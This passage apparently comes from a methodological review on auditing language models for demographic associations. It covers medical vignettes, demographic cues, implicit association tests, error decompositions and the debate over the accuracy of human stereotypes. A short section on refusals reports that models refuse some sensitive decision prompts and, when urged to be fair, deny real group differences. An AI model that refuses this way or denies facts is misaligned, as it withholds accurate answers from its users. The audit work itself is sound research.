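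The tests covered 12 post-trained models, which were told to match the numbers in the prompt. On the marbles and a set of word problems, a fixed rule that gave 70% to the more numerous option was closer to the right probabilities than any of the models. Irrelevant details also affected the answers. GPT-4o mini often favoured whichever option came first and Llama 3.1 8B whichever came second, and swapping one colour word for another could change the pattern.

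In these tests, post-training made models put more of their probability on the valid answers, but it also concentrated that probability on one of them. The entropy of the answers fell to roughly half of what it should have been. If a tuned model assigns 99.7% probability to "a woman" when asked about a nurse, its estimate of the share of nurses who are women could be almost anything above half.

The same models can often state a distribution that they can't reproduce one answer at a time. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) reported this for human opinions. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested it with ten kinds of prompt and measured total variation distance, the amount of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. A model that always called heads for a fair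 coin would be 0.5 away from the right distribution. Eight of the prompts asked for one draw per reply, some with step-by-step reasoning or a warning about bias, and the distance ranged from 0.43 to 0.52. The other two asked for the whole distribution in one reply, as a list of examples or as probabilities, and the distance fell to 0.03.

Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) report in *Sample What You Say* that better prompts and sampling settings only partly close the gap, and they propose a training method to close it. In *BehaviorBench* (2026), most general-purpose models were more accurate when they stated a distribution, but models built to predict human behaviour tended to be more accurate when sampled. One of these, Centaur-70B, ranked second when sampled and last when asked to state the distribution.

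A model's answer probabilities sometimes come close to population shares. *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?* (2026) compared the two on six survey questions. The error was about two percentage points for medical debt, but 13.3 points for having a retirement account and 23.5 points for a question about parenting. Errors could be larger within groups. On one question about work, 62.4% of women who reported traditional values gave a certain answer, to which the model assigned a probability of 19.7%. An auditor should therefore treat a next-token probability as a population share only after checking that the two agree on similar questions with known answers.

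### Invented patients

Medicine is a good area for testing open-ended generation because teachers use invented patients and health agencies publish figures on real ones. In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, Docking, Li and colleagues (2026) had two models, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, write short case descriptions of US patients. Both models work through a problem in writing before they answer. Using ten different prompts, each model wrote 1,000 descriptions for each of 18 conditions, 36,000 in all.

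Docking and colleagues defined misrepresentation as a group's share of the vignettes minus its share of real US cases. If Black patients made up 60% of the HIV vignettes and 40% of real US cases, misrepresentation would be +20 percentage points.

| Group | o3-mini, median (range) | DeepSeek-R1, median (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +44 (−12 to +75) | +31 (−21 to +81) |
| White | −8.2 (−56 to +33) | −21 (−63 to +41) |
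| Hispanic | −14 (−27 to +0.7) | −8.8 (−26 to +53) |
| Asian | −4.6 (−37 to 0) | −4.4 (−35 to +47) |
| Women | −27 (−47 to +31) | −23 (−47 to +33) |

o3-mini was off by more than 20 points for at least one racial group in 14 of the 18 conditions, and DeepSeek-R1 was in 16. For sex, o3-mini had errors of that size in 10 conditions and DeepSeek-R1 in 12. An earlier study of GPT-4 by Zack and colleagues, whose methods Docking and colleagues followed, found them in 12 conditions for race and 12 for sex, with a median error of +15 points for Black patients. The newer models were no better on race and may have been worse, although the comparison is loose because nobody reran GPT-4 with the new prompts.

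These results could mean that the models have learned inaccurate figures for who gets each disease, or that they have learned accurate figures but still describe a typical patient every time. To investigate, Docking and colleagues examined the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 wrote out for 20 of its vignettes. When choosing a patient, the model described diseases as "more prevalent in" certain groups but gave no figures. Docking and colleagues see this as support for the typical-case explanation, and suggest that reasoning about demographics might even amplify the skew.

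The typical patient in these vignettes can't always be the most common one. In one condition, DeepSeek-R1 underrepresented White patients by 63 percentage points, so they must make up at least 63% of real cases. They would have been overrepresented if the model had always written about the most common kind of patient. In another condition, it overrepresented Black patients by 81 points, so they must make up at most 19% of real cases and at least 81% of the invented ones.

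The phrase "more prevalent in" suggests another rule, choosing the group by representativeness instead of by its share of patients. Suppose a group makes up 13% of the population and 19% of the people with a disease. The disease is more prevalent in that group, yet 81% of patients belong to other groups. Assigning nearly every patient to that group would confuse a higher rate of disease with a majority of patients.

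Some results for heart disease fit neither rule. Krieger, Hameed and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 and GPT-4o write 15,000 vignettes each on 15 conditions for *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms*. Men were 88% of GPT-4's patients with high blood pressure but about 49% of real ones, and 90% of its patients with heart failure but about 50% of real ones. Since about half of real patients are men, men are neither the usual patients nor the distinctive ones. GPT-4 may have encoded the wrong sex ratio, or it may have reproduced a habit of medical writing. GPT-4o did somewhat better, overrepresenting men by an average of 19 percentage points in 11 conditions and women by 17 points in the other four.

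An auditor can separate the two explanations by asking the same model, in a new conversation, what percentage of US patients with the condition belong to each group. Suppose 40% of real patients are Black and 90% of a model's invented patients are. An estimate near 40% would show that the model has the right figure but doesn't apply it when writing a vignette. An estimate near 90% would point to a wrong figure, and one near 60% to a combination of both problems. The auditor could also ask for 100 patients in a single reply, chosen to represent everyone with the condition. If about 40 of them were Black, the model could apply the right figure when asked for a representative group. Docking and colleagues report no such estimates, so the cause of the skew in their vignettes is still unknown.

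The vignettes can still do harm when the model's estimate is accurate. A medical student who reads a hundred of them may conclude that a disease hardly occurs outside one group, even if each patient is a reasonable example. The test also doesn't cover how a model treats a particular patient. Krieger and colleagues examined that separately by changing only the sex in 50 real patients' notes and asking GPT-4o for likely diagnoses. It ranked the correct diagnosis lower for the woman in eight cases and for the man in three, mostly by small amounts.

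The people a model invents are sometimes close to real ones. In *Using Zero-Shot LLM-Generated Survey Data for Geographically Explicit Population Synthesis* (2026), a GPT model and a Gemini model generated survey respondents for Colorado and Mississippi. Both correctly gave Coloradans better general health and exaggerated the difference only slightly.

### Names, dialects and labels

Audits that measure how a model treats people from different groups need some way to indicate the user's group. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice of cue affects the results. They wrote requests for advice about health, salaries and the law for which the correct answer should not depend on the user's race or sex. They indicated the user's group with a first name, a statement such as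 "User is a Black male", or an earlier conversation by a member of the group. For race, they also used dialect, translating the request into African American Vernacular English. This produced 14.8 million prompts for Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2.

The kind of cue affected the answers more than the group it indicated. The changes in the answers had an average correlation of about 0.66 when two kinds of cue indicated the same race, compared with about 0.98 when one kind of cue indicated different races. This made conclusions about bias unstable. In eight of the nine combinations of model and subject, one cue showed an advantage for Black users and another showed a disadvantage, with confidence intervals that didn't overlap. The same was true of sex in eight of nine combinations. An audit with a single cue would have found a different direction of bias from the majority of cues 32% of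 the time for race and 23% for sex.

One reason is that models often don't infer the group from the cue. When asked the user's race, GPT-5.2 answered "Black" for 99% of the prompts that stated it, for 9% to 36% of those with typically Black names, depending on the name list, and for about 10% of those written in African American English. Cues also carry other information, such as how formal the writing is. OLMo 2 never inferred that a user writing in the dialect was Black, yet the dialect changed its answers more than it changed the other models' answers. An auditor who used only dialect might call this an association with Black people when it could be a response to informal grammar. The dialect comparison was also less balanced than the others, because it compared African American English with standard English that gave no sign of the writer's race.

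Naming the group creates a different problem. People write "Black president" more readily than "White president", because in much American writing a person whose race isn't mentioned is assumed to be White. Test sentences that all name the group are therefore more unusual for some groups than for others. In *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models*, Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2024) inserted six racial labels into sentences from three published test sets and had models classify each sentence as positive, neutral or negative. One neutral sentence was about a person whose mother taught them everything they know about a group's culture.

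On the test set with that sentence, most of the models misclassified positive or neutral sentences as negative more often when the label was "White" than on average across the groups. The same happened with "African American" in several models. Kohankhaki and colleagues doubt that this reflects real hostility to White people and attribute it to the strange wording, but they didn't test that explanation directly. The effect on negative classifications was smallest in the two newest models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. A simple precaution is to include a version of each sentence with no label, which shows how much of an effect comes from mentioning race at all.

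### Explicitly unbiased, implicitly biased

Indirect tests come from psychology, where the Implicit Association Test measures how quickly people sort words when, for example, female names share a key with words about home or with words about work. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, adapted it for models whose internal workings outsiders can't inspect. They gave the model a list of words and asked it to write one of two names or labels after each. It might, for example, choose between Julia and Ben for "wedding", "office" and a dozen other words.

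Suppose a model assigns each of seven home words and seven office words to either Julia or Ben. The score is the fraction of Julia's words that are home words, plus the fraction of Ben's words that are office words, minus 1. If Julia gets five home words and two office words, and Ben gets the rest, the score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or about 0.43. The score is 1 if the model follows the stereotype every time, 0 if there is no pattern, and −1 if the model reverses the stereotype every time.

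Bai and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, on 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. GPT-4 did well on existing bias benchmarks. When a question about two people lacked the information needed to answer it, GPT-4 correctly said so 98% of the time. But when the models were asked to pair words with social groups, as a group they showed significant bias for 19 of the 21 stereotypes. In one example, GPT-4 paired all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant ones with "black".

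The researchers then asked the models to make decisions. In one prompt, the model wrote profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and chose which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. The models again tended to follow the stereotypes. The tendency was much weaker when GPT-4 was asked about one person at a time. It answered yes to women studying science 91% of the time and to women studying the humanities 100% of the time.

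This gap between the explicit and indirect tests shows that a model can pass a benchmark and still make stereotyped choices when a prompt forces a comparison, but not that the model's information about the world is false. A perfectly informed model asked to assign Julia or Ben to "nurse", "hairdresser", "physician" and "carpenter" would choose Julia for the first two and Ben for the others, since most physicians and nearly all carpenters are men. It would score 1, as would a model that estimated that all nurses were women and all physicians men. The test measures the direction and consistency of an association, but not how large a difference the model would estimate.

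Jessica (2024) responded to an early version of the study in a statistics blog post, *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?* She argued that some associations with women are worth keeping because they are true, and guessed that doing yoga is one. She doubted that developers could remove the unwanted associations for every possible prompt without damaging the ones worth keeping, and proposed judging a bias partly by how often people would really use prompts that produce it.

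The calibration defence doesn't cover GPT-4's pairing of "awful" with "black" in the study, because no statistic could make that match correct. The pairing is evidence of a link between a group and a negative tone, which may well come from how people write.

A one-point rise in the word score was associated with about 2.7 times the odds of a discriminatory decision. This link is also less certain than it looks, because GPT-4 did both tasks in a single prompt, on closely matched subjects, so its first answers may have influenced its second. Bai and colleagues warn against comparing their scores with people's, since the human test measures reaction times, and say that an indirect measure does not show whether a bias is conscious. All eight models are now several generations old.

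### Refusals and trained caution

Post-training teaches models to avoid offensive statements, and this can hide an association without removing it. In the study by Bai and colleagues, models refused about 20% of the decision prompts, most often those about guilt and weapons, but none of the word lists. An auditor who used only the decisions and discarded the refusals would have lost many answers on the most sensitive subjects.

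Discarding refusals can reverse a result. Suppose a model would follow a stereotype in 60 of 100 decisions and go against it in 40, but refuses 30 of the 60. Only 43% of the 70 remaining answers follow the stereotype, so the model seems to lean against it. An auditor who counts the refusals can conclude only that the model would follow the stereotype in between 30% and 60% of decisions.

A model can also express caution by answering "There isn't enough information." This is correct when a question gives no grounds for choosing between two people, so it reveals nothing about the model's associations. The same answer would be evasive if the question were what percentage of nurses are women. Models can extend this caution to facts. Wang and colleagues found that prompts to be fair made models deny real differences between groups.

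Caution seems to lower models' scores on factual questions more in some cases than in others. Plečko and colleagues set 169 tasks, 118 of which mention sex or race. Most models did slightly worse on those 118 than on the other 51, but the difference was too small to explain the poor results overall.

### A minimum protocol

These problems suggest four requirements for any test of an association:

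- **At least two methods.** One should be a direct request for a percentage, and the other should resemble how people will use the model, such as writing stories or choosing between candidates. The auditor should run them in separate conversations and decide beforehand what a perfectly informed model would answer to each.
- **Reordered options.** With two options, the auditor should use both orders equally often. With many, a random selection of orders will do. Plečko and colleagues used every order up to a limit of 120.
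- **Several wordings.** These should include different ways of indicating the group and, where possible, a version that doesn't mention it. The auditor should report the result for each wording, because an average can hide a reversal. Each wording also needs enough repeats. With 100 answers split about evenly, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, and with 1,000 it is about three.
- **Refusals counted.** The auditor should report how often the model refused or gave an evasive answer for each group, and how the result would change if all the refusals had gone one way or the other.

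## Scoring the answers against real figures

Suppose an auditor asks a model what percentage of workers in each of five occupations are women, then looks up the real shares. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Occupation | Real share of women | Model's estimate | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 98% | +8 |
| B | 70% | 86% | +16 |
| C | 50% | 62% | +12 |
| D | 30% | 34% | +4 |
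| E | 10% | 10% | 0 |

The auditor could report that the estimates are off by 8 percentage points on average, or that they put the five occupations in the right order. Both statements are true, but the second makes the model look much better. Psychologists who study the accuracy of people's stereotypes have long had the same problem, and auditors can use their methods.

### Discrepancy and correspondence

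Discrepancy is the distance between the estimates and the real figures. Correspondence is how closely the estimates rise and fall with the real figures across a set of items, and researchers usually measure it with a correlation. Jussim describes these as the two main types of stereotype accuracy in *Chapter 16. What Constitutes Evidence of Stereotype Accuracy?* (2012). Judd, Ryan and Park had used both in *Accuracy in the Judgment of In-Group and Out-Group Variability* (1991), comparing people's judgements of how varied a group was with self-ratings from random samples of its members.

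The simplest measure of discrepancy is the mean absolute error, the average size of the errors regardless of direction. In the example it is (8 + 16 + 12 + 4 + 0)/5 = 8 points. Averaging the errors with their signs gives the elevation error, a constant shift of all the estimates above or below the real figures. It is also 8 points here because no estimate is too low.

The correlation *r* measures correspondence. It is 1 when the estimates lie exactly on a rising straight line against the real figures, and 0 when there is no straight-line relation. Here it is about 0.99. The slope of the best-fitting line is 1.14, so when two occupations differ by 10 points in reality, the model's estimates tend to differ by 11.4. A slope above 1 suggests exaggeration, where the estimated differences point the right way but are too large. Psychologists have several explanations for exaggeration, but an auditor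 can measure it without choosing between them.

### Splitting the error into three parts

If the auditor squares the errors before averaging them, the result divides exactly into three parts:

mean squared error = (difference of means)² + (difference of standard deviations)² + 2 × (product of the standard deviations) × (1 − *r*)

The difference of means is the elevation error. The standard deviation measures how widely figures spread around their mean, so the middle term is large when the model's estimates vary too much or too little across occupations. The last term is zero when *r* is 1, and grows as the estimates depart from a straight-line relation with the real figures.

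In the example, the squared errors are 64, 256, 144, 16 and 0, which average 96. The estimates have a mean of 58 and a standard deviation of 32.496, against 50 and 28.284 for the real shares. The three parts are:

- (58 − 50)² = 64
- (32.496 − 28.284)² ≈ 17.7
- 2 × 32.496 × 28.284 × (1 − 0.99224) ≈ 14.3

Two-thirds of the squared error therefore comes from the model putting the share of women too high overall.

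The method goes back to the psychologist Lee Cronbach, who studied how well people predict one another's answers to questionnaires. Cronbach (1954), in *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"*, divided the squared error into four components. Two of them concern differences between individuals, which don't arise when a model gives one figure per group. The other two are elevation and what Cronbach called stereotype accuracy, which is how well a person predicts the average answer to each question relative to the others. Cronbach's formula for stereotype accuracy combines the spread and the correlation. Kobayashi and Salam (2000), in *Comparing Simulated and Measured Values Using Mean Squared Deviation and its Components*, separated the spread from the correlation, which gives the formula above. They found the three parts easier to interpret than a correlation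 and a regression line because the parts add up to the total error.

The table below compares the model in the example with three other invented models. All four have a mean absolute error of 8 points.

| Model | Estimates for A to E | Elevation error | Slope | *r* | Mean squared error and its parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98, 86, 62, 34, 10 | +8 | 1.14 | 0.992 | 96 = 64 + 17.7 + 14.3 |
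| Too high throughout | 98, 78, 58, 38, 18 | +8 | 1.00 | 1.000 | 64 = 64 + 0 + 0 |
| Flattened | 78, 62, 50, 38, 22 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.998 | 83.2 = 0 + 81.3 + 1.9 |
| Scattered | 95, 60, 60, 20, 15 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.959 | 70 = 0 + 1.5 + 68.5 |

The mean absolute error alone doesn't distinguish the four models. Judged only by *r*, the flattened model would look nearly perfect, although it shrinks the gap between A and E from 80 points to 56. A model that answered 49, 47, 45, 43 and 41 would have an *r* of exactly 1, even though its answers for the five occupations are almost the same.

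The slope can also mislead when *r* is low, because it equals *r* multiplied by the ratio of the two standard deviations. If *r* is 0.5 and the estimates are spread 1.5 times as widely as the real figures, the slope is 0.75. A slope below 1 would suggest that the model understates the differences, even though its estimates are too spread out. An auditor should report both standard deviations along with the slope.

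Cronbach described a case in which a single score was hard to interpret. Researchers asked members of groups to predict what percentage of their group would agree with various statements, and the leaders' predictions had smaller errors. The leaders may have known their groups better, or they may just have chosen percentages in about the right range. In another study Cronbach cited, people estimated what share of the population could pass each item on an ability test. The estimates had an average correlation with the real figures of 0.73 for the best judges and 0.56 for the worst. After the researchers told them how hard a few of the items were, the averages rose to 0.77 for the best judges and 0.73 for the worst. An auditor could try the same with a model by putting a few real figures in the prompt. If the errors on the other items shrink, part of the problem was how the model used the scale.

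### When guessing the average would do better

An auditor can judge a mean squared error of 96 by comparing it with the error of a baseline that always predicts the average, like the one Plečko and colleagues used. In the example, this baseline would predict 50% for every occupation and have a mean squared error of 800. The model's error is 88% lower (1 − 96/800), a reduction forecasters call a skill score.

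Murphy (1988), working on weather forecasts, showed that a skill score with this baseline equals the squared correlation, *r*², minus a penalty for the wrong slope and a penalty for the wrong mean. In the example, the score is 0.98 − 0.02 − 0.08 = 0.88. The correlation alone shows only how well the model could do if someone corrected its slope and mean.

Cronbach found that a person with some real knowledge can do worse than this baseline. Suppose a model's estimates have the correct mean and standard deviation (28.3 points) and correlate with the real shares at 0.4. Their mean squared error is 2 × 800 × (1 − 0.4) = 960, compared with the baseline's 800. Shrinking the estimates towards the mean until their standard deviation is about 11.3 points (0.4 × 28.3) would reduce the error to 672. The error is lowest when the estimates' standard deviation equals the real one multiplied by the correlation,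 *r*, so estimates that correlate weakly with the real shares should be close together.

Cronbach illustrated this with eight applicants for jobs as interviewers. They interviewed one another and predicted one another's answers to questions such as how at ease they had felt. One applicant's predictions of the average answers correlated at 0.92 with the real averages. But the predictions varied too much from question to question, so the applicant got a poor score for stereotype accuracy.

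An auditor shouldn't rank models by squared error alone. Yang (2015) warned weather and climate forecasters that squared error favours smoother forecasts when forecasts correlate weakly with observations. An auditor who relies on it could likewise reward a model for making groups look alike when the model was only hedging.

### Stereotyped errors and unflattering errors

The examples so far concern one attribute across several occupations. Many audits test several attributes of one group, and the auditor may want to know whether the errors follow the stereotype or make the group look bad. *Definition and Assessment of Accuracy in Social Stereotypes* (Judd and Park, 1993) proposed a separate measure for each. Stereotypic inaccuracy is the average error on attributes that fit the stereotype minus the average error on attributes that contradict it. Valence inaccuracy is the average error on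 favourable attributes minus the average error on unfavourable ones.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an auditor tests a model's estimates for accountants on four attributes.

| Attribute | Fits the stereotype? | Favourable? | Real share | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Yes | Yes | 60% | 75% | 50% |
| Dull | Yes | No | 30% | 45% | 40% |
| Adventurous | No | Yes | 40% | 35% | 30% |
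| Reckless | No | No | 20% | 15% | 30% |

Both models have a mean absolute error of 10 points. Model 1 exaggerates the stereotype of accountants, with a stereotypic inaccuracy of 20 points and a valence inaccuracy of 0. Model 2 makes accountants look worse overall, with a stereotypic inaccuracy of 0 and a valence inaccuracy of −20 points.

These measures need attributes of all four kinds. If every attribute on the list fits the stereotype, a model that gives high percentages for everything will seem to be stereotyping. Judd, Park and colleagues (1995), in *Stereotypes and Ethnocentrism*, built a suitable list by interviewing eight Black and White students at the University of Colorado. They chose 17 attributes for which both groups agreed on whether each was stereotypical and whether it was favourable. Another 94 first-year students then estimated what percentage of Black and of White first-year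 students had each attribute.

Jussim argues in *Chapter 12. Accuracy* that components like these are informative but that researchers can study accuracy without them. Jussim also points out that a simple correlation removes many of the artefacts that worried Cronbach. But an auditor is sometimes looking for a constant shift, which a correlation ignores. An auditor who already has the model's estimates and the real figures can also calculate the components easily.

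### More women, same stereotypes

The levels and the order of the models' answers pointed to different conclusions for the stories in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*. The researchers collected 75 stories for each of the 106 occupations from each of the ten models, in separate conversations. They asked for the main character's full name and used software to infer the character's sex from it. The software agreed with the researchers' own labels for 98.8% of a sample of 3,000 stories.

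The human ratings, used as a baseline alongside the labour statistics, came from a 2003 study in which people rated how male or female each occupation seemed on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers converted the ratings to percentages, with 1 as 0% male and 7 as 100%. The converted ratings are better for ranking occupations than for estimating what share of workers people thought were men, since someone who gives an occupation a 4 may not think that exactly half its workers are men.

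They compared the order of the occupations using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of occupations that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without ties, a tau of 0.6 means that the two rankings put 80% of pairs in the same order. The table shows six of the ten models.

| Model | Average shift in men's share against labour statistics (points) | Tau with labour statistics | Tau with human ratings |
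|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | −14.0 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −20.0 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o | −19.0 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −19.5 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | −29.2 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −17.5 | 0.34 | 0.46 |

Across the models, women made up at least 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, and men did so in only five. Yet when the occupations were ranked by their share of women, the order still followed familiar stereotypes, and for every model it was closer to the human ratings than to the labour statistics. An auditor would have had to check both the overall shares and the ranking to see that the characters had shifted towards women while the stereotyped order remained.

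The shift is much better established than the preference for one baseline over the other. The two values of tau differ by only 0.03 to 0.12, or roughly 1.5 to 6 pairs in every 100, and the study gives no margin of error for the difference. The results from the ten models also aren't independent, because they share the same occupations and baselines. The labour statistics were at a disadvantage too, because they combine writers and authors, for example, into one category. The ratings separate them, so only the ratings could match a difference between the two in the stories.

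The researchers suggest that post-training caused the shift, partly because men were the main characters in 82% of stories by GPT-2 XL, a model from before post-training became common. GPT-2 XL also differs from the newer models in size and training text, so this comparison is weak. The stage-by-stage results from Gadhia and colleagues are better evidence.

### Too few items, or unrepresentative ones

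A correlation based on only a few items is very uncertain. If *r* is 0.80 across five occupations, the standard 95% confidence interval runs from −0.28 to 0.99. Across 106 occupations, it runs from 0.72 to 0.86.

Auditors can estimate the uncertainty of almost any score with a bootstrap. They draw occupations at random from their list, allowing repeats, until they have as many as they started with. They recalculate the score, repeat the process a thousand times or more, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. For the elevation error of 8 points in the five-occupation example, this gives an interval of 3.2 to 12.8. That interval is probably too narrow, because five occupations are too few to show reliably how much other occupations would vary.

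The auditor should resample occupations as well as individual stories, because more stories about nurses and carpenters don't show how the model would treat plumbers. To compare two baselines, the auditor should calculate both scores on each resampled list and take the difference. Cronbach also recommended testing with two independent sets of items, which would show whether a model that does well on one set does well on the other.

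The choice of items can also inflate a correlation. Contreras (2025), in *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, compared the share of men in generated images with their share of the workforce. The study used software from Aymara, where Contreras works, to write prompts for 75 professions, 25 of them stereotypically male, 25 stereotypically female and 25 neither. The correlation with US labour statistics was 0.87 across all the professions, but only 0.39, 0.45 and 0.55 within the three categories.

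Part of the difference comes from how widely the real figures vary. Suppose a model's answers scatter randomly around the real figures with a standard deviation of 15 points. If the real shares have a standard deviation of 29.5 points, roughly as in the full set of professions, *r* will be about 0.89. If their standard deviation is 12 points, *r* will be about 0.62, although the model is just as accurate. An auditor can avoid this by drawing occupations at random from an official list, or from every part of its range, and by reporting errors in percentage points alongside *r*.

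Choosing items by looking at the model's answers is also risky. Gadhia and colleagues chose their 15 occupations partly based on a preliminary audit, and included male-dominated jobs that the untuned model assumed women did. An average over those 15 could therefore overstate how far the model leans towards women across occupations, though their check of 84 occupations showed the same lean. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) lists the 11 occupations out of 67 for which the image generator Midjourney depicted a woman. A published share of women is available for eight of them, and for seven of those it is above the 47.1% average for all US workers. The list can't show how many mostly female occupations Midjourney illustrated with a man.

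### Errors in the real figures

Sampling error in the real figures can make a perfect model look inaccurate. Suppose the five real shares come from a small survey and each has a standard error of 10 points, as it would with about 25 respondents in an evenly split occupation. A model that gave the true shares would have an expected squared error of 100, slightly worse than the 96 in the example. Its correlation with the survey would be about 0.94 instead of 1, because only 800 of the survey's variance of about 900 would come from true differences between occupations, and √(800/900) ≈ 0.94.

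The auditor can reduce the problem by combining several years of data or leaving out occupations with few respondents. The auditor can also simulate a perfect model by adding random errors of the right size to the published figures, then score the result against the originals and treat that score as the best any model could be expected to get.

Some errors are harder to estimate. Gadhia and colleagues had to match "scientist" to a broad category that covers the life, physical and social sciences. Contreras used four language models to find the labour statistics, took the median of their answers for each profession, and checked that the answers were similar. But models trained on similar text can give the same wrong figure, and it is circular to test models against figures that other models supplied. Copying the figures from the official table would avoid both problems.

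Mistakes in classifying the model's answers can also distort the result. When Gadhia and colleagues tested their classifier on stories whose character had a stated gender, it labelled 90.5% correctly and gave 5.5% the opposite gender. If such mistakes are equally common for men and women, a model that wrote 90% of its nurses and 10% of its carpenters as women would appear to have written about 85% and 15% as women. These mistakes alone would lower the slope by about a tenth. An auditor can measure the classifier's error rate on a hand-labelled sample and correct for it.

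### Floors, ceilings and errors that cancel

A share can't go above 100% or below 0%, so a strong tendency may produce only a small error near either end. For example, a shift of 20 points towards women is impossible in an occupation that is already 93% female. In Contreras's study, five of the 13 models drew a man every time for the stereotypically male professions, so the images couldn't show which of the five had the strongest tendency to draw men.

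One remedy is to include enough occupations in the middle of the range. Another is to compare odds instead of percentages. In the five-occupation example, the largest error in percentage points is for occupation B, where the model's share of women is 86% and the real share is 70%. But the model's odds that a worker is a woman are 2.6 times the real odds in B and 5.4 times in A, where the model's share is 98% and the real share is 90%. If every story about an occupation has a character of the same sex, the odds are zero or infinite, so statisticians often add 0.5 to each count.

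Averages can also hide errors in opposite directions. In Contreras's study, Amazon's image generator Nova Canvas drew men in 48.6% of its images, almost the same as their average share of workers in the professions tested. But it drew men in 37.5% of images for stereotypically female professions, where they are 17% of workers, and in 64% for stereotypically male ones, where they are 81%. With about 25 images in each category, the margins of error are about 19 points, but the two errors clearly differ from each other. Nova Canvas still got the study's highest fairness score, because the score measures how close the images are to an even split rather than to the actual share of men in each profession.

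Contreras concluded that the image models as a whole amplify real differences between professions, and reported that they drew too few men in stereotypically female professions. The study's own averages contradict the second claim, since men appeared in 22.5% of those images and make up 17% of the workers. The models drew too many men in all three categories, by about 5.5 points in the stereotypically female professions, 18.5 in the neutral ones and 12 in the stereotypically male ones. They somewhat exaggerated the gap between the stereotypically male and female professions, which was 70.5 points in the images and 64 in the workforce, but the larger problem was an elevation error, an overall shift towards men. An auditor can avoid this mistake by listing the real share, the model's share and the signed error together for each category and model before calculating any combined score.

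## Are human stereotypes accurate? The evidence and the dispute

The methods for scoring a model's estimates come from research on whether people's beliefs about groups match the facts. Psychologists have argued for decades over what that research shows. The dispute matters to an auditor because a model may learn people's beliefs from their writing. Jussim is the best-known defender of the view that many stereotypes are accurate. Some of his critics doubt the evidence, while others think an accurate belief about a group can still be faulty.

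### Jussim's case

Jussim defines a stereotype as a belief about a group, whether true or false. Many psychologists had defined stereotypes as inaccurate, but he argues that this makes no sense if any belief about a group can be a stereotype. It would then be inaccurate to believe that two groups differ and also inaccurate to believe that they don't. If only false beliefs counted, researchers would have to prove a belief wrong before calling it a stereotype, and they have rarely done so.

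Jussim counts a study as evidence only if it measures what people believe about a group and compares those beliefs with a criterion. A study showing only that people think in a biased way doesn't qualify. Jussim, Stevens and Honeycutt (2018), in *Unasked Questions About Stereotype Accuracy*, date the first qualifying study to 1978, more than fifty years after the journalist Walter Lippmann introduced the idea of a stereotype. Researchers have since published over 50 such studies, using criteria that include census data, pooled results from earlier studies, and self-reports from representative samples. The studies leave out beliefs that aren't factual claims, such as "I don't like the Dutch" or "girls should wear pink".

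Jussim calls an estimated percentage accurate if it is within 10 points of the real figure, partly accurate if it is 10 to 20 points off, and inaccurate beyond that. For traits measured on a scale, the cutoffs are a quarter and a half of a standard deviation. When beliefs are correlated with real figures, he calls the beliefs accurate if the correlation is at least 0.40, moderately accurate if it is between 0.25 and 0.40, and inaccurate if it is lower.

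The results depend heavily on whether researchers score a group's average beliefs or one person's. In the reply to Bian and Cimpian that SPSP published, Jussim gives the example of a class of 30 students who estimate the college graduation rates of five demographic groups. Correlating the class's average estimates with census data measures the accuracy of a consensual stereotype, meaning one that a group shares, while correlating one student's estimates with the same data measures the accuracy of that student's personal stereotype.

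The table shows the percentage of correlations in Jussim's collection that were above 0.30 and the percentage above 0.50. It covers studies whose criterion came from a suitable sample of the stereotyped group.

| Stereotypes about | Above 0.30, consensual | Above 0.30, personal | Above 0.50, consensual | Above 0.50, personal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other groups, such as occupations | 100% | 100% | 96% | 63% |
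| Gender | 100% | 79% | 94% | 58% |
| Political affiliation | 100% | 89% | 100% | 33% |
| Race | 95% | 47% | 95% | 18% |
| National character | 43% | No figures | 43% | No figures |

Jussim calls stereotype accuracy one of the largest findings in social psychology because only about 5% of all effects in the field exceed a correlation of 0.50. For race and sex in the United States and Canada, Jussim and colleagues put the average correlation at 0.70 or more for consensual stereotypes and above 0.40 for personal ones. The gap is largest for race, where nearly all the consensual correlations exceed 0.50 but fewer than one in five of the personal ones do. Jussim's statement that about half of all personal correlations exceed 0.50 therefore overstates the accuracy of personal stereotypes about race.

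Jussim also examined the size of the errors, using 34 studies of racial, ethnic and gender stereotypes. In the studies where this could be measured, more of the consensual judgements fell in the accurate range than in either of the other two. When people were wrong, they understated the differences between groups more often than they exaggerated them. Americans' stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans, by contrast, were right about the direction of the differences but typically overstated them by half a standard deviation or more.

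Selective publication might explain some of these high correlations. Jussim replies that, given the size of the effects, only about 1% of the studies' correlations should have failed to reach statistical significance, and far more did. If journals had been leaving out nonsignificant results, there should have been fewer than expected. This is a reasonable argument against one kind of publication bias, although the extra nonsignificant results could also mean that some stereotypes are much less accurate than others.

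### Is 0.40 a high standard?

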